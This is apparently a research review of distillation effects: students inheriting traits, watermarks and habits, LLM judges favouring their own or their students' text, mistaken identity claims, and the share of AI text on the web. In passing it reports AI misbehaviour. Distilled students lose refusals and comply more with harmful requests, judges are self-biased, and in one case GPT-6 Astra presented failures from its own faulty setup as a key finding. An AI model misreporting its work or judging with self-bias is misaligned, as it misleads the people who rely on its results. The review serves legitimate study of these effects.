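| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

At the highest strength, the Qwen student took on 61% of its teacher's change and the Llama student 32%. The students in the first row trained on answers to the same questions from an unsteered teacher, so ordinary fine-tuning can't explain the increase. But König and colleagues didn't also try steering with a random vector, so some of the effect might come from any disturbance that makes the training text slightly odd. The students were also copies of their teachers, which is the best case for passing on a hidden trait.

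Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a related effect between different models. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B to choose human safety when it conflicted with a business goal, and another to choose the business goal. Both versions then answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the students trained only on correct answers. In invented workplace decisions, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time if its teacher favored safety and 31% if its teacher favored the business goal. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

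Much of the difference came from about 2% of the tokens, at positions where the two teachers would have written different words. Many were ordinary words like "how" and "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the training loss reduced the difference by 59% for Granite and 29% for Qwen.

Tang and Yen also tested how often the students complied with openly harmful requests, and found no consistent pattern. They take this to mean that the trained disposition transfers more reliably than other kinds of safety behaviour. But the two teachers barely differed on these tests, so the students had almost no difference in refusals to inherit. On SORRY-Bench, for example, both teachers complied with 31% of the requests.

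### Students that refuse less after training

Even a deliberate attempt to pass on refusals can fail. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on its responses. The table shows how often the students gave unsafe answers to a different set of harmful prompts. The rate for o1-mini was 3.1%.

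| Student | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Of the increases in the third column, only Llama's was small enough to be chance. About a third of o1-mini's responses discussed sensitive subjects at length while avoiding anything harmful, rather than plainly refusing. A student trained on them might learn to discuss such subjects without learning to avoid the harmful parts. Two of the students trained without these responses were safer than they had been before training. Removing the responses also made the training set smaller, so some of the improvement may have come from disturbing less of what the students already knew. All three students also got worse at school maths, which suggests that the training did some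 general damage.

Distillation on ordinary questions can weaken refusals too. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on harmless instructions, using both the reference answers and the probabilities of a larger model from the same family. Gemma-2-2B complied with 16% of the requests in SORRY-Bench before distillation and 51% after.

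The student seems to have lost its own refusals through further training and probably did not inherit the teacher's willingness to comply. In the same study, Gemma complied with 53% of the requests after training on the reference answers alone, with no teacher involved. On another test, HarmBench, a Llama student's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% with distillation but only to 23% with the reference answers, so the teacher may have further weakened refusals there.

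The format of the training text made a large difference. Without the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, Gemma's rate rose only to 19%. The researchers conclude that the student's format matters most, but their results are less clear, because Gemma's rate also stayed below 20% when only the teacher or only the student had the markers.

A student's overall refusal rate can hide changes in what it refuses. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) reports that training small models barely changed how often they declined ambiguous questions. But the trained models gave stereotyped answers to questions that the reference model had reliably declined, far more often than random sampling would explain. Distillation had a larger effect than ordinary fine-tuning. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models refused more often than ordinary chat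 models in tests about private information. But they declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, although the right response was usually to say that they didn't know.

Choosing a more capable teacher doesn't solve the problem either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) distilled reasoning about safety and found that some larger, more capable teachers produced less safe students than weaker teachers did. None of the studies described here compares students trained on the same teacher's answers with and without an outside filter, so the prediction about withheld answers remains untested.

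### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented verbal habit in a commercial model is the frequent mention of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces how its models came to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after GPT-5.1's release. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

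The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found it concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a hidden instruction to use playful language and show enthusiasm about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". That works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other answers.

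The instruction explained only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction.

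OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then have strengthened the habit. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became fine-tuning data, and training on them could have made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overused, but most uses of "frog" were relevant.

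OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

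The goblin habit began in reinforcement learning, so it was in the model's weights before any sampler acted on its outputs. The habit's increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with models inheriting habits from reused text, but doesn't prove that they do. OpenAI published no comparison between versions of GPT-5.5 trained with and without the creature examples. The same reward may also have been part of GPT-5.5's early training, which could have caused the increase without any reused text. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered the training data, but a drop in goblins after both changes wouldn't show which one caused it.

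Because of the Codex instruction, the tool's answers would mention goblins less often than GPT-5.5 does by default, so a competitor's model trained on them would probably pick up less of the habit.

### Words that many models overuse

Other habits appear in models from many companies. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared creative writing by 67 models with human text and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the lists, and "leaned" and "muttered" were each on 82%.

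These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. The baseline for single words was general English, where "muttered" and "grinned" are much rarer than in stories, so human fiction would seem to overuse them too. The evidence for phrases is stronger because their baseline was mostly fiction. After common words were removed, "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 69% of the models.

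The lists were more alike within model families than between them. Models could have picked up shared phrases by training on each other's text, but they also learn from much of the same human writing. Human preferences are another possible cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites research showing that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text, which would push different companies' models towards the same phrases.

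Direct evidence of inheritance comes from models whose training text is known. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a student model trained on a teacher model's text can inherit many of the teacher's verbal habits. A classifier trained to tell which of five chatbots wrote a text was right 97.1% of the time. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference between the chatbots was in word choice alone. Sampling settings were much harder to detect. When the classifier had to tell two sampling methods apart in text from one Llama model, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reader is therefore more likely to notice habits that come from a teacher's weights than the effects of its temperature.

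Researchers can sometimes trace a habit to particular documents. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A few thousand examples can evidently establish a habit, whoever wrote them.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) studied habits of action in SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but its choices among them were less varied. The paper suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help students succeed. The evidence is thin, since successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and failed runs shared 19.3%.

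Some well-known signs of AI writing have faded. *SlopBench* (2026) counted sixteen kinds of sign, including "delve", "as an AI" and em dashes, in several types of text. Six of them were no more likely to appear in the typical model's writing than in people's, in any type of text where the benchmark scored them. Em dashes showed the largest gap between models and people, but part of that gap may be due to the age of the human texts. A list of old habits can therefore miss what a new student model has learned.

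Banning one habit can also create another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write stories, and found that two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. When they gave the models a list of overused names to avoid, the models repeated other names instead, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. If a provider used such a ban, student models would be trained on stories that repeat the replacement names instead of Elara and Elias.

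## Do models recognise or favour the text of the models they learned from?

A model that judges answers can favour those from student models trained on its text, even when it can't tell which answers came from those students. Some models can recognise their own writing, but others fail simple tests of this ability. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the temperature setting, watermark or steering vector used to generate the training text changes what a student recognises or favours.

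Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. Self-preference is a tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from another source. An identity claim is the model's answer when asked which model it is. A model can show any one of these without the others. For example, it might prefer its own answers because they contain long lists, which it rates highly, or call itself Claude because its training text contained that claim. *AwarenessBench* (2026) notes that models normally have no memory of earlier conversations, so they have to judge authorship from patterns in the text.

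### Low surprise as a cue

A model's surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity measures its average surprise over a text. Training lowers a student's surprise at its teacher's text, because the loss measures that surprise. If the student ends up writing like the teacher, the teacher's surprise at the student's text should also be low. Either model might then treat low surprise as a sign that it wrote the text, or that the text is good.

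A distortion complicates this. The earlier teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the provider adds 1 to C's logit when generating text, and a student learns the resulting distribution perfectly. The table shows each model's average surprise per token, using natural logarithms.

| Text | Teacher's surprise | Student's surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 0.96 |
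| Biased towards C | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

When the student started as a copy of the teacher, training reduced the gap in surprise between biased and unaltered text from 0.21 to 0.07. But the unaltered text was still less surprising to the student than the biased text, and low-temperature text was the least surprising. Recognition based on surprise alone would therefore favour low-temperature text, which the student never saw, over the biased text it learned from. The biased text stood out only when the student was compared with the teacher, because it was the only text the student predicted better.

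### The tests of 2024

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested both whether models recognise their own text and whether they prefer it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles at temperature 0. They then gave each model its own summary alongside one by a person or another model, and asked it to pick either the one it had written or the better one.

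GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two GPT models. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did much better than chance, and it rarely labelled any summary as its own, even when it was. All three models favoured their own summaries, but their choices also depended on the order of the two texts. Swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

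Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own summaries, and accuracy rose above 90%. Models that recognised their summaries better also favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference. As a control, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, and these models showed the same relationship. This suggests that the relationship isn't limited to recognition training, but fine-tuning may also make a model more decisive about any choice between two texts, which would move both scores together.

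*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text partly by length, because its texts were usually longer than the alternatives. With all texts trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own text from human text, but mostly not from that of other chatbots. In a harder test with one text at a time, it did better than chance on three of four datasets, with accuracies of 57% to 66%. The base model scored about 50% on all four.

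Low perplexity, meaning that the model finds a text unsurprising, would have been a good cue in these tests, but Llama 3 didn't seem to use it. Its answers barely correlated with perplexity, and it would usually have done better by relying on perplexity alone. The researchers also found a direction in its activations linked to claims of authorship. Steering along this direction made the model claim almost any text as its own, and steering the opposite way made it disown almost any text.

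### Newer models disagree

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise their own writing in a set of texts. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. When asked whether they had written a text of about 500 words, the models were right 72.3% of the time on average, less than the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When asked to pick the author from a list of the ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance.

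For the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with a few well-known developers. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model in the test. GPT-5's reasoning for some of its "no" answers was that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. A low score can therefore result from caution or a mistaken belief about other models, as well as from an inability to detect a difference.

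These failures do not necessarily contradict the 2024 results. Llama 3 succeeded mainly when its text was compared with human writing, while Bai and colleagues compared chatbots with each other, and chatbots share much of their vocabulary. Results from other studies are also mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it.

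Measurements inside the models give more evidence that models recognise their own text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Tran (2026) found that 13 of 25 downloadable models represent their own messages differently from other text.

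G. and Lindsey found no such difference in base models. In OLMo-3-32B, it first appeared after fine-tuning on example conversations that the model hadn't written, so training on someone else's text can be enough for a model to start responding differently to its own. The results don't show whether the model responds the same way to text by whoever wrote the examples. The researchers traced part of the effect to surprise: when they changed the model's internal measure of surprise at the last token, its certainty about the next one changed too. But when they asked models whether someone else had written part of their answer, the models used a different mechanism, which may be why internal measurements and direct questions give different results.

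*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of a provider's settings. Llama 3.1 70B was shown about 30 one-sentence news summaries of each kind and asked whether it had written them. For its own summaries, the probability of "yes" was 0.85 to 0.88 at every temperature tested up to 1.0, but fell sharply at 2.5 and above. Hidden instructions had a larger effect than ordinary temperatures. The probability was 0.89 for summaries the model had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate.

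Surprise can't be the whole explanation here either. The model found famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easy to predict, yet it correctly said that it hadn't written them. It also claimed its base model's summaries about as readily as its own, so it may have been judging whether it could have written a text rather than whether it had. When G. told the model to judge as a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of whether it claimed a text was how much more certain it was about the text in that role than as the ordinary assistant. This resembles the comparison between two models in the three-token example, but the evidence is only a correlation.

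### Judges and familiar text

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, so self-preference can distort rankings and training. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that nearly all the judges it tested favoured text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. By this account, a judge favours its own text because it is familiar, and would also favour familiar text from a teacher or student model.

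Later studies found that familiarity doesn't fully explain why judges favour their own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with others of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. The ratio was 1.48 for programming, rising to 1.88 for programs that the judge recognised as its own, and 1.03 for health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) showed that changing the author label can change the score of the same item. In one comparison, judges gave their own items an average of 5.16 when the label was correct and 4.60 when it named another author.

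Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. The study found that greater capability did not reduce a model's preference for its own output when judging, and could increase it.

Self-preference is often hard to separate from quality, because a strong model's answers may deserve higher scores. Comparing a model's text with human text can't show whether the model prefers its own text or AI text in general. A model may also simply overlook its own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment. Astra set a length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of runs produced no answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

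### Preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour their students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used base models as students because chat versions might already have learned from another chatbot. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks with 1,305 questions in total.

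The preference leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose two students compete, and each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%. The table shows the average scores over both benchmarks.

| The two teachers, who also judge | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
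| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but the score can't show which judge is biased. Apart from ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so both halves of the score measure the same disagreement between the two judges. One biased judge and one fair judge could produce a high score. All the high scores involve Gemini, as they would if only Gemini favoured its student. Alternatively, the GPT-4o and Llama students may have written so similarly that neither judge had much reason to prefer its own.

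The researchers ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. In one, the first students wrote the training text for a second set of students. The original teachers still favoured the second students descended from them, with a score of 22.3% when the second round used new prompts, so whatever the judges responded to had survived two rounds of training. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies. It rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

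The judges mostly could not tell which answers came from their students. They were right 41% to 53% of the time on single answers and 30% to 52% on pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The answers therefore contained clear traces of the teacher, and the judges could favour their own students' answers without being able to identify them.

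Style and formatting seem to account for part of the preference. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing their formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Having one model rewrite all the answers also makes them more alike, so any rewriting might have caused some of this drop.

The effect on public rankings is less certain. Three versions of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes. Three related models are too few to show that their training caused the difference.

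These experiments test how teachers judge their students' text, and there is less evidence about how students judge their teachers' text. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that students' judgments moved towards their teachers', so a student may well favour its teacher's text too. However, they measured this agreement on other models' answers.

### Models that give the wrong name

Models often misidentify themselves. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named another organisation as their developer, most often OpenAI. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models who they were, nine named the right family every time, but Z.ai's GLM-4.5 called itself Claude in five of its ten answers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists earlier cases, including Google's Gemini-Pro, which called itself Baidu's Wenxin when a user asked in Chinese.

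Distillation could easily lead a model to identify itself as its teacher. If a teacher's answers include "I am Claude", the student learns to write it. The name can come from a change made during generation, because providers often state it in the model's hidden instructions. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) treats such mistaken identity claims as a sign of distillation, and describes a model that refused to play a role and then identified itself as Claude.

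But chatbot transcripts on web pages could have the same effect. Even if a developer never collected answers from Claude or ChatGPT, its scraped text can contain many conversations in which users ask a chatbot its name. If the developer adds few examples with the right name, the model will mostly answer with the names of the chatbots quoted most often. The Gemini case fits this explanation better than distillation, because Chinese web pages probably quote Baidu's chatbot more often than English ones do. When users questioned the origins of iFlytek's Spark model, the company also blamed a common dataset.

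A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. The model may have made the name up, or a few leftover transcripts might have been enough to teach it, since a few refusals can teach a model to refuse a whole subject. A correct name is not evidence against distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found that Phi-4, which was designed to learn from GPT's text, did not make the most identity mistakes, and suggests that its developers had chosen the identity-related data carefully. A teacher's word choices and a watermark's statistical trace are better evidence of where a model's training text came from, because they are much harder for a developer to delete than a name.

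### An experiment on distortions and self-recognition

Changes made during text generation may plausibly affect whether a model recognises or favours the text of the models it learned from. Student models learn the watermarks and temperatures of their training text, and steered text becomes easier for them to predict. Some judge models favour text that is easy to predict. But connecting these findings is an inference, because G. varied the temperature of the text the model judged, not the text it had learned from.

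In a direct test, one teacher model would answer the same set of prompts five times: unaltered, at a temperature of 0.7, with a green-list watermark under two different keys in turn, and with a steering vector. The researchers would fine-tune several fresh copies of the same chat model on each version. They would then show each student pairs of new answers to the same question, equal in length, and ask which one it had written and which was better. They would also record the probability each student assigned to each answer, and ask each student its name.

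The most useful comparison is between the two keys. Both watermarks disturb the text equally, so only training would explain why a student trained on key 1 prefers key 1 text to key 2 text. Students trained on key 2 should show the opposite preference. A one-token window would be a good choice, because Gu and colleagues' students learned that watermark well. Steering would need a similar control, such as a second vector of the same strength.

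If the students failed the recognition task, the researchers could fine-tune them on a few hundred examples of it, as Panickssery and colleagues did. If a student trained on text watermarked with key 1 then learned to recognise such text faster than a student trained on unaltered text, it would have had the information before fine-tuning but not used it.

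## How much of this can reach a model through scraped web text?

About a quarter of the pages in a recent web crawl contain text that AI wrote or edited, so a model trained on the web now learns from a lot of AI text. But any single provider's watermark or steering vector affects only a small part of the web, whereas most of the students described so far trained on text from one teacher with one set of settings. Habits that many providers share are more likely to pass to a model trained on the web, because they appear in more of its training data.

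### How much of the web is AI text?

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers often use for pretraining, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. In August 2026, about 24% of these pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with about 2% in early 2023. Since January 2025 the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. It varied a lot between kinds of page:

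| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central 0.001% of sites, by links | 11.6% |
| Least central 90% of sites, by links | 27.5% |

These numbers depend on software that guesses whether AI was involved. Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, and for English pages also Binoculars, which tests how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. To measure false alarms, they ran both on pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, although they had set its threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on test data. It also missed about 27% of fully AI-generated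 English text and 64% of non-English AI text. The estimates in the table correct for both kinds of error, but the correction is weakest for non-English pages, because more than half of them were in languages that none of the test data covered.

The Pew Research Center got a much lower number with the same classifier. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Pew didn't correct for missed text, but that explains only part of the gap. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 27.5%, the corrected share would be

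$$\frac{0.10-0.01}{0.725-0.01}\approx 13\%$$

The rest may come from how the researchers prepared the pages. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages, while Pew Research Center scored all the body text and chose a different threshold. Nobody has tested how much each choice matters, so the share for English pages is uncertain by a factor of about three.

New pages contain more AI text than old ones. Pew found signs of AI text in 35% of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read. The marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 dated English articles through three detectors. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the share of new articles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed at about half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found faster growth over the same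 period. The two findings can both be true because Visokay and colleagues counted old and new pages of every type, and about four fifths of the growth came from less central sites, which include those of many small businesses and local organisations.

A training corpus may contain a smaller share of AI text than the latest crawl, because developers can combine crawls from many years. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues found, a corpus that drew equally on every month from January 2019 to August 2026 would have AI text on about 6% of its pages. All these studies also count pages, while developers measure corpora in tokens, so a page where AI rewrote one paragraph counts the same as a page that AI wrote entirely.

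### Laws and deployed watermarks

Scraping software usually keeps a page's text and discards the file's metadata, so a watermark in the choice of words can affect a model trained on the text, but a label in the metadata can't.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't specify that kind of mark, but Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and providers had until 2 December to bring older models into line, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A voluntary code is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to combining signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Slaughter and May confirms that this includes text, and Information Age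 notes that the rules exempt very short text.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible notices on much AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage but don't require watermarks. A visible notice in a page's text could get into a training corpus, and a student model might then learn to write it. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

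Three large providers now watermark at least some of their text:

| Provider | Method | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Most of its AI-generated text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API customers worldwide (who run OpenAI's models from their own software) if they opt in |

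Google had deployed SynthID-Text in Gemini by 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude's text would carry a watermark, and says it applies the watermark everywhere because it has no reliable way yet to limit it to one region (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support the watermark. For six of the older ones, it may be missing if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. OpenAI started in October 2026 but said it was not making text watermarking "a global default at launch" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). The August 2026 crawl therefore contained almost no watermarked text from OpenAI and very little from Anthropic. Later crawls will have more. Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls its sampler and can leave a watermark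 out.

OpenAI's method, textGrain, may also be harder for a student to learn. At each position, the software divides the vocabulary into blocks, and the key determines which blocks to favour (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*). Averaged over keys, every token keeps its original probability. Under Aaronson's scheme, the key completely determines the next token, but textGrain lets the key reduce the randomness of the choice by at most a share $\beta$ of the entropy $H(p)$, the model's uncertainty about the next token. If $\beta$ is small, the watermarked distribution for one key stays close to the model's original distribution $p$, so a student learns less about the key from each token. This is an inference from the design, since none of the student experiments described earlier used textGrain.

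A European Commission (2026) study of marking techniques defines a mark's reliability partly by how difficult it is "to learn and forge". A student model that has learned a watermark can forge it without anyone intending this.

### A diluted watermark

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose that AI wrote 30% of a corpus, that 20% of this AI text came from one provider that watermarks everything under one key, and that half of the watermark survives editing. The share of the corpus that still carries the provider's mark is

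$$0.30 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 3\%$$

If AI wrote only 6% of the corpus, as in the estimate for a corpus spanning several years, the share would be 0.6%.

The assumption that half the watermark survives is reasonable for moderate editing. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, and 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. If the detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread before and after editing, their average excess over chance fell less sharply, to about 43% of its original size. The detector misses most edited passages because it judges each short passage separately, while a student model learns from all of them together.

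Many watermarks depend on preceding tokens, which leads to a similar figure. With a two-token window, a position keeps its mark only if the token and the two before it are all unchanged. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, $0.75^3$, or about 42%, of positions keep their mark. With a four-token window, about 24% do.

How much of the mark must survive for a detector to find it also depends on the watermark. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens and the model typically gave its first choice a probability of 90%. Ignoring constant factors, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's formulas imply that the best possible test needs about 3% of positions to keep their mark under Aaronson's scheme and about 10% under the basic version of textGrain. The theory describes only how these requirements change with the length of the text, so the exact percentages could be quite different.

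Sander and colleagues found a trace in fine-tuned students at a share of 5%, without having the students' own training text. The 3% in the example is not far below that. But a share that leaves a detectable trace in fine-tuning may not leave one in pretraining, for several reasons.

If 3% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining corpus is watermarked, that is 300 billion tokens, more than 400,000 times as much watermarked text as in the 5% experiment. The larger amount doesn't strengthen the distortion in the target, which depends only on the watermarked share, but it lets a student estimate the target more precisely. In the earlier three-token example, a distortion in 3% of the text would stand out from chance after about 23,000 occurrences of the same context. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each pair of tokens would occur about 9,800 times on average in a corpus of this size, and common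 pairs would occur far more often. Pretraining could therefore teach a model parts of a two-token watermark that a small fine-tuning set couldn't.

Other differences make a trace less likely. Sander and colleagues trained their student models on the same data three times, while a pretrained model may train on a page only once. A provider might change its key periodically, which would split its 3% into several weaker watermarks. The student may also divide words into different tokens from the provider's model, so the windows don't match exactly. After pretraining, the developer trains the model further, which weakened the trace in earlier experiments without always removing it.

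A provider would also have to test a competitor's model without knowing which of the provider's answers the competitor had collected, and tests without that knowledge worked less well even on fine-tuned models.

No published experiment appears to have trained models from scratch on ordinary scraped text, trained others on the same text with the AI-generated parts removed, and then tested both for a provider's watermark or other settings. The closest is a pretraining test by Sander and colleagues, but they repeated the same watermarked exam questions in batch after batch.

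### What adds up across providers

Suppose that five providers each wrote 4% of a corpus. If all five use a phrase ten times as often as people do, an ideal student will use it 2.8 times as often as people do:

$$0.80 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 10 = 2.8$$

If the corpus included text from only one of the providers, the trained model would use the phrase 1.36 times as often. The result is the same whether the phrase comes from a model's weights or from a hidden instruction.

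Watermarks don't add up in this way. Suppose each of the five providers uses its own key, and each watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 80%. Text from the other providers is as likely as human text to match any one provider's green lists, so that provider's detector would find 51.2% green tokens in an ideal student's output, however many of the others also use watermarks. Anthropic notes that another company's watermark would have a different key even if the method were the same, so Google's and Anthropic's versions of SynthID-Text shouldn't reinforce each other.

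There is already evidence that shared habits are accumulating on the web. Bestvater and colleagues counted several of them on English pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
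| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

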